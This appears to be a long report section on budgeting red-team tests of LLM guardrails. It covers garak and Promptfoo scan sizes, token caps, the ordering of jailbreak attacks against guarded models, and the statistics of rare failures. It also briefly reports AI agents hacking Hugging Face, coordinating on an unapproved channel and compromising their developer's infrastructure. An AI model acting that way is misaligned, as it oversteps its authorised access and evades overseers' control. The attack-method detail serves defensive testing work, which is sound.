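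Running only selected probes can save far more time, but the tester learns nothing about the attacks left out. TrustyAI estimates about five minutes for a set of three probes and about two hours for a set based on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks. An earlier version of its manual listed about eight hours for the OWASP set, using a small model with 7 billion parameters. Hardware, parallel settings and the choice of probes could explain the difference, so testers can get a better estimate by timing a scan on their own system.

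garak's ready-made "fast" configuration picks light probes. This selects attacks by how little they cost, which may have little to do with the risks of a particular chatbot. A company worried about leaked personnel files would do better to choose the relevant probes by name or by risk category.

Testers can also skip some scoring, which is the only cut they can reverse later, by applying the skipped scorers to the stored responses. By default, garak uses each probe's main scorer and skips the optional ones. For example, one probe uses prompts that beg for a Windows 10 product key. Its main scorer checks for text in the form of a key, while an optional one checks for signs that the model refused. A response that goes along with the request but contains no key would pass the first check and fail the second.

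A tester who is short of time should therefore start by running the scan in parallel, splitting it into separate jobs and raising the rate limit. If the scan still takes too long, the tester can postpone optional scoring, and then reduce generations, prompts or probes only if that isn't enough. A tester who is short of money has fewer choices, because the first three changes save time but no tokens.

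Even the default scan leaves out the inactive probes and the optional tools that paraphrase, translate or encode prompts before sending them. It also targets one language at a time, so scanning a chatbot in five languages would take about 400,000 requests.

Another setting, "lite", is on by default. According to garak's documentation, it only controls a warning that the results may not be thorough, but NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, written for the company's service, describes it as limiting the scan to fast versions of probes. Users of that service can check the report to see which probes actually ran.

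### How Promptfoo's limits compare

Promptfoo, which OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends to developers, starts from far fewer tests. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each of which writes prompts aimed at one weakness. The default is five tests per plugin, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. These are five different prompts, whereas garak's five generations are responses to the same prompt. "Five tests per weakness" in a report could therefore mean either, and the two provide different evidence.

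Promptfoo can also rework each prompt using attack techniques that it calls strategies. A copy of its example settings on DagsHub, a site for sharing code and data, gives this formula:

tests = tests per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies)

With all 157 plugins and two strategies, the scan comes to 2,355 tests. Some strategies make several attempts per test, so the number of requests can be much higher. If each reworked prompt took ten attempts, the scan would send about 16,500 requests, still only a fifth of the number garak sends by default.

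The smaller scan may waste fewer requests, because Promptfoo has a model write the prompts to suit the tester's description of the application. But a new scan can contain new prompts, so to measure the effect of rails, a tester should generate one set of prompts and run it against the system with and without the rails.

The parallel setting in Promptfoo's red-team configuration applies to writing the prompts, not to sending them to the system under test. It allows four prompt-writing requests at a time by default, and adding a delay between these requests reduces the limit to one.

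Most of Promptfoo's advice on saving effort involves testing less. Its developers suggest removing irrelevant plugins and giving more tests to the important ones. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* recommends fewer tests and plugins for attacks that take several turns, because of the cost. This saves money where each test is most expensive, but a system could look safe because the scan included few long conversations.

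Promptfoo's optional limit on message length can also exclude attacks from a scan. Promptfoo discards reworked prompts that exceed the limit, so a tester who set it at 280 characters, as in one of the tool's examples, would never send the very long prompts that defeated some of Kramár and colleagues' activation classifiers.

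## Checking whether a limited budget has narrowed the testing

Garak's faster settings let testers run fewer tests when a system is expensive, but that doesn't mean testers do so. No published study appears to vary the cost of a system's safety layers and record which tests people then drop. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns tests of what AI agents can do, where cost limits are easier to see than in tests of guardrails.

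### What evaluators say about their limits

UK AISI comes closest to saying directly that cost limits its tests. It measures how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks, and testers in that field usually cap the steps, tokens, time or money an agent can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, says these caps keep tests "affordable and comparable". The caps therefore give every model the same chance as well as limiting cost. They apply to the agent's own work, and the post does not discuss safety layers.

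Until recently, capping tokens did little harm because older models tended to get stuck early, and a higher cap mostly led to more failed steps. AISI found that this changed with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. A tester who chose a sensible cap in early 2025 and kept it may therefore have narrowed the test without deciding to save money.

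Other evaluators describe a general shortage. *The situation we are in*, a Substack post, includes a statement that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. They are also struggling to build benchmarks and read developers' safety claims, which takes skilled staff as well as computing power. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money may not be its main constraint.

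Some AI companies have agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that this access may achieve little if the evaluators get too few resources. The warning is about the future and doesn't identify which tests a shortage has already removed.

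Lack of access can also narrow a test. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. No amount of money would have let them catch problems that arose earlier, while the company was using the model internally. A late start also leaves time for fewer tests, and a reader can't tell from the published results alone whether a tester ran out of time or money.

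Promptfoo's advice to run fewer multi-turn tests, described earlier, links a specific cut in testing to cost. It shows what one toolmaker recommends, but not how many users follow the recommendation.

### What a token cap removes

In *More compute, more capability* (2026), UK AISI gave agents very large token budgets and tracked how their scores rose as they spent more. On its narrow cyber tasks, it tested 11 leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. A tester who capped the budget below 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks.

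A cap removes the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs increase with the time a skilled person would take. AISI compared the two across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found roughly this relationship:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to successfully attack "The Last Ones", one of the institute's simulated networks. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

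Losing the long tasks greatly lowers one common measure of ability, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made progress look faster, because the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

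Testers have an understandable reason to stop early, because each further gain takes more tokens. In UK AISI's cyber tests, every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining 5.4 points takes 2 million extra tokens when the budget is 2 million, and 25 million extra when it is 25 million.

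Single runs are still affordable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. A full evaluation costs far more because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each. At $10 a run, testing five models ten times on each of 78 tasks would cost $39,000.

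Irregular suggests using the cost per success to choose a token cap. In a guardrail test, the equivalent is the cost per failure found. As the cap rises, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI recommends looking for the lowest point.

This method avoids waste, but it can narrow a test. In an invented example, 100 runs with a low cap cost $200 and produce 40 successes, or $5 per success. With a high cap, they cost $480 and produce 48, or $10 per success. The low cap is better value, but it misses eight successes. If the test is meant to show whether a model can do something dangerous, those eight may matter more than the other 40.

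These findings may not apply to guardrails, because UK AISI did not vary any safety layers. It also notes that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

A similar effect is plausible in guardrail tests, though. A cap on the tokens or time spent on each attack would cut off long conversations first, and rails that use tokens on every turn would make the attacker reach the cap sooner. At the average token use in the blogger's test described earlier, a 50,000-token cap that included the rails' tokens would allow 76 requests without rails but only 46 with them.

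In both kinds of test, a cap that is too low makes the system look safer than it is. It makes an agent look less capable of causing harm and guardrails look harder to get past.

### The cost of one outside investigation

An investigation by METR shows how expensive outside scrutiny can be. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. The investigation used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026).

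The investigators had to study records of what the agents had already done. Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, did most of this analysis and described more than a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for days. Spending all the credits on these transcripts would allow at most $400 for each. The equivalent expense in a guardrail test is running the scorer. Scoring a short chatbot answer may cost less than producing it, but scoring days of an agent's work can be expensive.

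Because there were so many transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" and noted that the tools were about as capable as the agents they were analysing. A tester with too much material can therefore accept less reliable scoring instead of running fewer tests, and a count of the tests would not show the difference.

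The investigation was also narrow. It focused mostly on July 7 to 13, according to METR's introduction, which beSpacific reposted. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned fixes. The introduction doesn't give cost as the reason for these limits, and having only six days on site would have restricted the work whatever the budget.

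METR also may not have had to pay $400,000 in cash. It took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it says on its website that AI companies have given it tokens for evaluations. Even if it paid the full amount, that would be less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it had recently raised. A smaller group without such funding or free tokens could not have done the same work.

### Whether falling prices make up for larger tests

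AI is getting cheaper quickly, which should make testing cheaper too. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold fall per year.

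Knowing whether tests have grown faster than prices have fallen would require records of what testers paid each year for comparable work. UK AISI's figures allow a rough estimate for agents. The institute found that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, time horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months, or increased about sixfold per year. If the trend is 60% steeper with the larger cap, the yearly increase is about 17-fold. Given the relationship between task length and tokens, the longest tasks that models can do would then need between 3 and 17 times as many tokens each year as the year before.

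The price estimates fall within that range, so tests that keep up with the most capable agents could be getting either cheaper or more expensive. A test with a fixed list of short prompts doesn't grow in this way, so lower prices should reduce its cost more.

But testers can't take full advantage of the lower prices. The 13-fold fall is in the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and a tester has to use the model under test. If that is a company's newest and most expensive model, a cheaper one that now matches last year's best doesn't help. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models.

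Testers can, however, choose a cheaper scorer or attack-writing model. In the earlier invented example, a prompt that passes every rail costs 1.75 units, including 0.5 for the scorer. If the scorer cost one-thirteenth as much, the total would fall to about 1.29, a saving of 26%. The saving would be larger where scoring makes up most of the bill, as long as a model only as capable as older ones is good enough. Such a model might not have been good enough for METR's investigators, who used tools about as capable as the agents they were studying.

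The cost of a test also depends on its timing. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. A tester who can wait a few months before scoring stored responses might therefore pay much less, but someone testing a system just before its launch usually can't wait.

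### How to find out directly

An experiment could show whether expensive safety layers lead people to test less. Researchers would recruit professional AI testing teams and give them the same chatbot, budget and deadline. They would randomly assign teams a low or high price for using the chatbot's safety layers. Other teams could get the low price but wait an extra two seconds per response, to separate the effect of delay from that of price.

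The chatbot must behave the same way for every team. If the researchers made one version expensive by adding rails, that version would also block more attacks, and teams might change their tests for that reason. Charging different prices for the same rails avoids this problem.

Each team would write a test plan before learning the price. The researchers would then record what the team ran, what it dropped and why. A fixed budget forces teams to respond to a higher price, so they should be free to choose how, such as by asking for more money or by cutting languages or long conversations from the tests. If most teams saved money without changing coverage, the claim that higher costs reduce testing would look weak, even though the layers had raised the cost.

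The researchers would also run all the planned tests themselves. Because every team tests the same chatbot, the researchers could then count the failures each team missed by cutting tests. Cutting 30% of the tests matters little if those tests would have found nothing new.

The experiment would need about 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point drop in coverage, if coverage typically differs between teams by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). Having every team test two chatbots, one at each price, could reduce that number.

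A company could check whether a limited budget has narrowed its testing by comparing its own records from before and after a change in price or rate limits. Test plans, saved settings and final reports show what a team intended to run and what it ran. Narrower testing after the change would be some evidence, although the team may also have changed its tests for other reasons, such as a new model or a closer deadline.

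### Signs of a narrowed test

Readers of a finished test report can look for the signs in this table. None of them proves that the tester was short of money, since each can have another explanation.

| Sign | What the test may have missed | Possible reason other than cost |
|---|---|---|
| All tests with guardrails use one main model | Failures that appear when the same rails protect a different model | The product uses only that model |
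| Every attack is a single message | Attacks that build up over a conversation | The system doesn't remember earlier messages |
| All prompts are in one language | Languages that the rails or the main model handle less well | The product is offered in one language |
| The safeguards are switched off | Failures of the rails, and attacks that they would have stopped | The tester wanted to measure the main model alone |
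| The tester used a round number of prompts from a larger set and gives no reason | Whatever the chosen prompts don't represent | The tester drew a random sample of a convenient size |
| The report gives no limits on tokens, turns, time or spending | Attacks that would have succeeded with a larger budget | The tester didn't think to report them |

A study of how to schedule attacks, covered in the next section, used only one model for its tests with guardrails. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra left out the production safeguards. A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the omission, because the company used a lot of it to attack the model with those safeguards on.

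Reports often omit the limits set on testing. AISI notes that some organisations now report the limits they set on agents, but that the practice is inconsistent. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens. Nor can they tell whether an attack on a guardrail failed because the guardrail was strong or because the tester gave up.

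The tester is better placed to check, and can do so by running a small random sample of the tests that the budget excluded. In the earlier example of 400 combinations of attack, topic, language and system path, the tester had the budget to test only 40. The tester could choose 30 of these and draw the other ten at random from the remaining 370. If one of the 30 chosen combinations produced a failure but five of the ten random ones did, the tester's choices probably missed many failures. Ten tests are too few to detect a small difference, and even if none of them produced a failure, dozens of the untested combinations could still be unsafe.

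## Choosing which attacks to run first

When a budget covers only some of the possible tests, the result depends on which ones the tester runs. In attack testing, that depends mostly on the order of the attacks. The tester has a library of known attacks, a list of harmful requests that the system should refuse, and a budget of attempts for each request. They try one attack after another on a request until one succeeds or the budget runs out. With 30 attacks and a budget of five attempts, the last 25 attacks never run, so a system can pass even if some of them would have beaten it.

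The obvious order is to start with the attacks that have succeeded most often. This works as long as their past success rates still apply. A new guardrail can change which attacks work best, because it may block one almost every time and hardly affect another.

### Four ways to order 30 attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), published in October, measured how much the order matters. The researchers took 30 published attacks that others had already rebuilt as working code and ran them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, and each request got at most five attempts. On GPT-5.2, they repeated the test with each of three guardrails:

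- Backtranslation works backwards from the model's answer to a plainer version of the request, which makes a disguised purpose easier to recognise.
- SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, because many attacks stop working when their wording changes.
- LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe.

The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks:

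- The fixed order ranks attacks by their past success rates, measured on 50 other requests without guardrails. It is the same for every request.
- The advised order adds a language model's opinion. GPT-4o reads the request, the past success rates, and descriptions of the target and of each attack, then ranks the attacks for that request. Its instructions discourage putting near-duplicates at the top.
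- Thompson sampling starts from the past success rates and updates them with results from the current test.
- The combined order uses past success rates, the language model's advice and the results so far.

### How results change the order

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing among options with uncertain success rates. For each attack, it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). The study set their starting values from the past success rate p:

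α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

Suppose an attack succeeded on 18 of the 50 earlier requests, so p = 0.36. Then α is 5 × 0.36 + 1 = 2.8 and β is 5 × 0.64 + 1 = 4.2. The distribution is Beta(2.8, 4.2), with a mean of 2.8 ÷ 7 = 0.40. Each success in the current test adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. After three failures the distribution is Beta(2.8, 7.2), and the mean is 2.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28. That is slightly below the starting mean of 0.29 for an untried attack with a past success rate of only 20%.

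The 5 in the formulas gives the 50 earlier results the combined weight of five new ones. If the earlier results had their full weight, the same three failures would lower the mean only from about 0.37 to 0.35. A low weight makes sense when the system has changed since the earlier tests.

Before each request, Thompson sampling draws a random number from each attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by those numbers rather than by their means. An attack with few results has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes high enough for it to be tried. The order stays fixed until the tester finishes that request. The results affect only later requests, so the first requests in a test benefit least.

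In the combined order, GPT-4o's top choice gets 30 points, the next gets 29, and so on. The method then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes) ÷ (1 + failures) to each attack's score. An attack with 19 failures and no successes loses about three points, or roughly three places, while an untried attack loses nothing. When a strong guardrail makes most attacks fail, the ones that the tester keeps trying move down the list and others move up.

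### How a guardrail made the old order stale

The order of attacks made a large difference to how many requests on GPT-5.2 failed within five attempts when LlamaGuard was in place, but little difference without a guardrail.

| Success within five attempts on GPT-5.2 | No guardrail | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 77% | 62% | 51% | 19% |
| Advised order | 79% | 67% | 54% | 28% |
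| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Combined order | 79.8% | 67% | 55% | 34.6% |

A tester who kept the fixed order would conclude that LlamaGuard cut the success rate by 58 percentage points, but with the combined order the cut was 45 points. LlamaGuard was the same in both cases, so the other 13 points came from using an outdated order. LlamaGuard's real benefit may be even smaller, because even the combined order ran no more than five of the 30 attacks on any request.

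LlamaGuard weakened some attacks by a larger proportion than others, which changed their ranking. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. The one that worked best against LlamaGuard had ranked seventh, so a tester who followed the old order and had five attempts never ran it.

The fixed order could also have misled a tester into stopping before the best attack, which was seventh. The success rate was 19% after three attempts and still 19% after five. The study's averages imply that 15 of the 19 successes came on the third attempt, and all 15 must have come from the same attack because the order never changed.

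An outdated attack order lowers the success rate most when testers can make only a few attempts. Under Backtranslation, the first attempt succeeded on 12% of requests with the fixed order and 39% with the combined order. After five attempts, the gap had shrunk to five percentage points.

With 100 requests, the 16-point gap under LlamaGuard is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps of two or three points in the table could easily be. Thompson sampling's results also depend on which requests come first. Across the five sequences the researchers tried, its success rate under LlamaGuard varied by seven points, while the combined order's varied by only one.

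Adapting the order can also make results worse. On Gemma-4-26B without a guardrail, the old record was still accurate, and Thompson sampling's random draws sometimes pushed good attacks down the list. Its first attempt succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 59% for the fixed order.

Past success rates are still useful. Without them, the fixed order became random, and its success rate on unguarded GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. Thompson sampling reached 64% without past success rates.

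Results from attacks on one model can help testers choose which attacks to run first on another. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose combinations of harmful requests and attack tactics. When the program was trained on Mistral-7B, 25% of its attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded. The success rate was 9% when combinations were chosen at random and 45% when the program was trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

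An adaptive order depends on accurate scoring. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated scorers on the same responses. One scorer wrongly flagged 34 answers from one model, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons. It had apparently reacted to the subject of the requests. With that scorer, Thompson sampling would promote attacks that the model had refused. In the worked example above, one false success would raise the attack's mean from 0.40 to 0.48.

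### What the attempts and the advice cost

With the fixed order, adding LlamaGuard raised the tokens used on attacks from 3,535 to 13,321 per request, nearly four times as many. Two changes multiplied together:

| | No guardrail | LlamaGuard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | 2.60 | 4.55 | 1.75 times |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,360 | 2,928 | 2.15 times |
| Tokens per request | 3,535 | 13,321 | 3.77 times |

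The extra attempts alone would have brought the total to about 6,200. The rest of the increase came from attempts using more tokens on average. LlamaGuard itself didn't necessarily use those extra tokens, because the tester got further down the list, where the attacks may be longer.

The language model's advice used far more tokens than it saved. Under LlamaGuard, the combined order needed 10,731 attack tokens per request, about 2,600 fewer than the fixed order, but GPT-4o used another 11,817 to rank the attacks. The combined order still used slightly fewer total tokens per successful attack than the fixed order (about 65,000 compared with 70,000). Thompson sampling used the fewest, about 45,000, because it needs no advice.

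On unguarded GPT-5.2, the advice helped little for the extra tokens it required. The combined order used four times as many tokens in total as the fixed order and succeeded on about three more requests in 100. The difference in cost would be smaller, because about 90% of what GPT-4o read came from a cache, and providers often charge less for cached input.

Thompson sampling is therefore the better choice for a tester who is short of money. Paying for advice makes more sense when attempts are limited, for example by a cap on requests per minute.

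These numbers come from one guarded model, so the size of the effect on other models is unknown. The guardrails are also old and simple. LlamaGuard dates from 2023, and the study ran each guardrail alone, whereas a layered system combines several. The attack library was fixed, while real attackers invent new methods. The 34.6% is what known attacks achieved in five attempts, and a determined attacker could do better.

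### Skipping, escalating and stopping early

A tester can also save attempts with simple rules. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a testing framework from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Part of it tests live AI agents through conversation, where every message costs money and counts towards a rate limit. It follows three rules:

- Skip what the agent can't do. The tester first works out which tools the agent has. If it can't retrieve documents, for example, the tester sends at most one light test for instructions hidden in documents.
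- Escalate only after a refusal. The tester starts with direct questions and moves on to heavier attacks if the agent refuses.
- Stop at the first confirmed finding of each type.

The skipping rule depends on an accurate list of tools. If the agent hides a tool or fails to mention it, a single light test may be the only chance to discover it.

Escalation takes cost into account, which the scheduling study's rankings did not. If the tester will stop at the first success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the cheapest order ranks attacks by:

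chance of success ÷ cost of an attempt

Suppose a direct question costs 1 unit and works 20% of the time, while a long conversation costs 20 units and works 50% of the time. If the second attack is run only when the first fails, starting with the question costs an average of 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 units, and starting with the conversation costs an average of 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 units. The question should therefore go first, even though it is less likely to work.

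The simplest test is a harmful request with no attack attached. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with plain requests and with the same requests rewritten as attacks. Three of the models gave unsafe answers more often to the plain versions. Those models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack, although scoring errors could also explain the result. In either case, plain requests take so little time to run that they are worth trying first.

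Stopping at the first finding makes sense when one failure is enough to require a fix. If an agent reveals a password, the company has to act whether this happens every time or one time in 50. But a tester who stops there misses two kinds of information.

Stopping at the first successful attack makes it hard to tell how common the failure is. Dividing successes by attempts doesn't help, because a success on the first try would count as a 100% success rate. If an attack works 10% of the time and the tester always stops at the first success, the calculated rates average about 26%. Yang and colleagues use a different method to test how well a model itself resists jailbreaks. They measure how often it fails by running many attacks on a large set of prompts.

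The other is how varied the failures are. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran three versions of one attack on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model. The versions succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88. On average, two of the three versions worked on each vulnerable request, but a tester who stopped at the first success would have found only one. If the developer then blocked only the strongest version, the other two would still have succeeded on at least 55 requests.

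The scheduling study also stopped at the first successful attack on each request. Its success rates therefore measure how many requests were vulnerable, but not how many of the 30 attacks would have worked on each. Stopping early also slows learning, because later attacks aren't tried on a request once an earlier one succeeds.

A tester could recover some of this information by running the whole library on five randomly chosen requests without stopping. That takes 150 attempts, compared with at most 500 for a full test of 100 requests with five attempts each. It would also update the past success rates after the guardrails change. Five requests are too few to rule out an attack, because an attack that works 30% of the time would fail on all five about 17% of the time. The results are therefore more useful for reordering the library than for shortening it.

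### Ordering by likelihood, harm or novelty

The methods in the scheduling study all start with the attacks most likely to succeed. This finds many failures, but they may be similar to one another. Zymet and colleagues measured this by running 10,000 attacks on Llama-3-70B with each of three selection methods: random choice, one that learned from results but kept exploring, and one that concentrated on what had already worked.

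| Way of choosing | Successful attacks | Different harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 |
| Exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Concentrating | 4,500 | 1,052 |

Concentrating on what had worked produced almost three times as many successes as exploring, but those successes covered fewer different requests. A tester who reported only the number of successes would make concentrating look like the better test. Such reports are common. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attack testing, and only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

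Ordering attacks by harm puts a serious failure ahead of a likelier but milder one. A simple way is to multiply each attack's chance of success by the severity of the result. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) assigns weights of one third, two thirds and one to failures of low, medium and high severity. The paper uses these weights to score models, but they could also be used to order attacks. An attack with a 40% chance of a low-severity failure would score 0.13, so it would run after one with a 15% chance of a high-severity failure, which would score 0.15.

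The weights can matter more than the success rates. With these weights, an attack with a 1% chance of a high-severity failure scores only 0.01 and would probably never run. If a high-severity failure counted as 100 times as bad as a low-severity one, that attack would rank above the one with the 40% chance. The tester should therefore set the weights before seeing any results.

Severe failures can also increase while the attack success rate falls. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades what AI agents did under attack on a seven-level scale, based on whether an action could be undone, affected other people or gave someone new access. One defence lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but cases at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. These numbers are too small to show that the defence caused the increase, but a tester who recorded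 only success or failure would have had no reason to investigate it.

Ordering by novelty reserves part of the budget for areas with few or no tests. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Microsoft Research, first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that, one test in four starts from a known case, and each of the others has a 55% chance of following up a weakness, so about 41% of these later tests are follow-ups. CART picks the category by Thompson sampling and separately requires each new test to differ from recent ones, for instance in language, format or setting.

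One test per category gives little evidence, because a category in which 20% of tests fail would pass its first test 80% of the time. Thompson sampling can return to that category later, but in CART's tests of AI agents, one category still took up most of the effort. CART also grades the severity of each failure, but its Thompson sampling only counts failures, so a trivial failure leads to as many further tests as a dangerous one.

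Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the method is designed to find weak spots. The rates also depend on which models write and judge the attacks, and ranged from 8% to 77% against a single target. Two systems' rates are comparable only if the tester used the same models for both.

Dividing tests equally among categories is a simpler way to make sure neglected areas get tested. Maple, Yucel and colleagues used 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests combinations of defences, groups similar attacks and gives each group the same number of queries. Equal division uses more tests on unpromising attacks, but outdated results can't skew it.

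Testers can compromise by keeping unlikely attacks in the test but giving them a smaller share of the budget. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on automated attempts to break into computer systems, recommends dropping unlikely options when time is short and keeping them when the aim is discovery. For a newly guarded chatbot, dropping them is risky even when time is short, because the old record may be a poor guide to which attacks are unlikely.

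The best order also depends on how the tester will use the results. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreak-Zero* that with fixed computing power, a test that covers more kinds of harm may have less varied or less realistic prompts. They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for unknown risks, variety when collecting examples for safety training, and realism when estimating how often real users will see a failure. A company that has just added a rail usually wants to know what still gets through, so it has good reason to reserve part of its budget for attacks that used to fail.

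## Deciding how often to repeat a test and when to stop

A tester has to decide how many times to run each attack. Repeats help find failures that occur only some of the time, but the same money could pay for new prompts. The best balance depends on whether the tester wants to find prompts that can cause failures, measure how often the system fails, or show that failures are rare.

### The chance of seeing an intermittent failure

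If a prompt fails with probability p each time and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n generations is:

chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | One generation | Two | Five | Generations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 299 |

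With garak's default of five generations, a tester would miss a 10% failure more often than not.

Guardrails make failures rarer, so a tester needs more repeats to see them. Suppose the main model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 20% of the time. Five generations would include at least one harmful answer 67% of the time. If the company adds an output rail that misses one in ten of these answers, the failure rate drops to 2%, and five generations reveal a failure only 10% of the time. The tester would need 56 generations to get back to 67%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the rail misses answers at random. If the rail always missed the harmful answers to this prompt, the failure rate would stay at 20%.

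In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each prompt ran 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much responses vary). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts on different runs, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. For one model, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends ten responses per prompt when the temperature varies.

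Ten responses may show what a model usually does, but finding rare failures takes more. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, ten responses will contain no failure about 60% of the time.

Repeating a test more times can reveal many more vulnerable prompts without changing the overall failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five generations per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe and 771 prompts failed at least once. With 150 generations per prompt, 7.54% of responses were unsafe, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once. Five generations were enough to measure the failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that failed with 150.

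Some of the extra prompts may have been flagged by mistake. If a scorer wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will flag 14% of completely safe prompts at least once in 150 generations. One of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found that about a fifth of those the scorer had flagged were not failures. A tester who runs many repeats should therefore have a person read the responses behind the rare failures.

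### What a clean result rules out

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

NVIDIA's evaluation of ABC bot included 215 tests. If 215 independent tests produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.4%. For 3,000 tests, it would be 0.1%. A single failure in n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 2.2% for 215 tests.

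The 3/n shortcut gives too high an upper bound on the failure rate for very small tests, where the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* works better. By that formula, five clean responses to one prompt rule out only failure rates above 45%.

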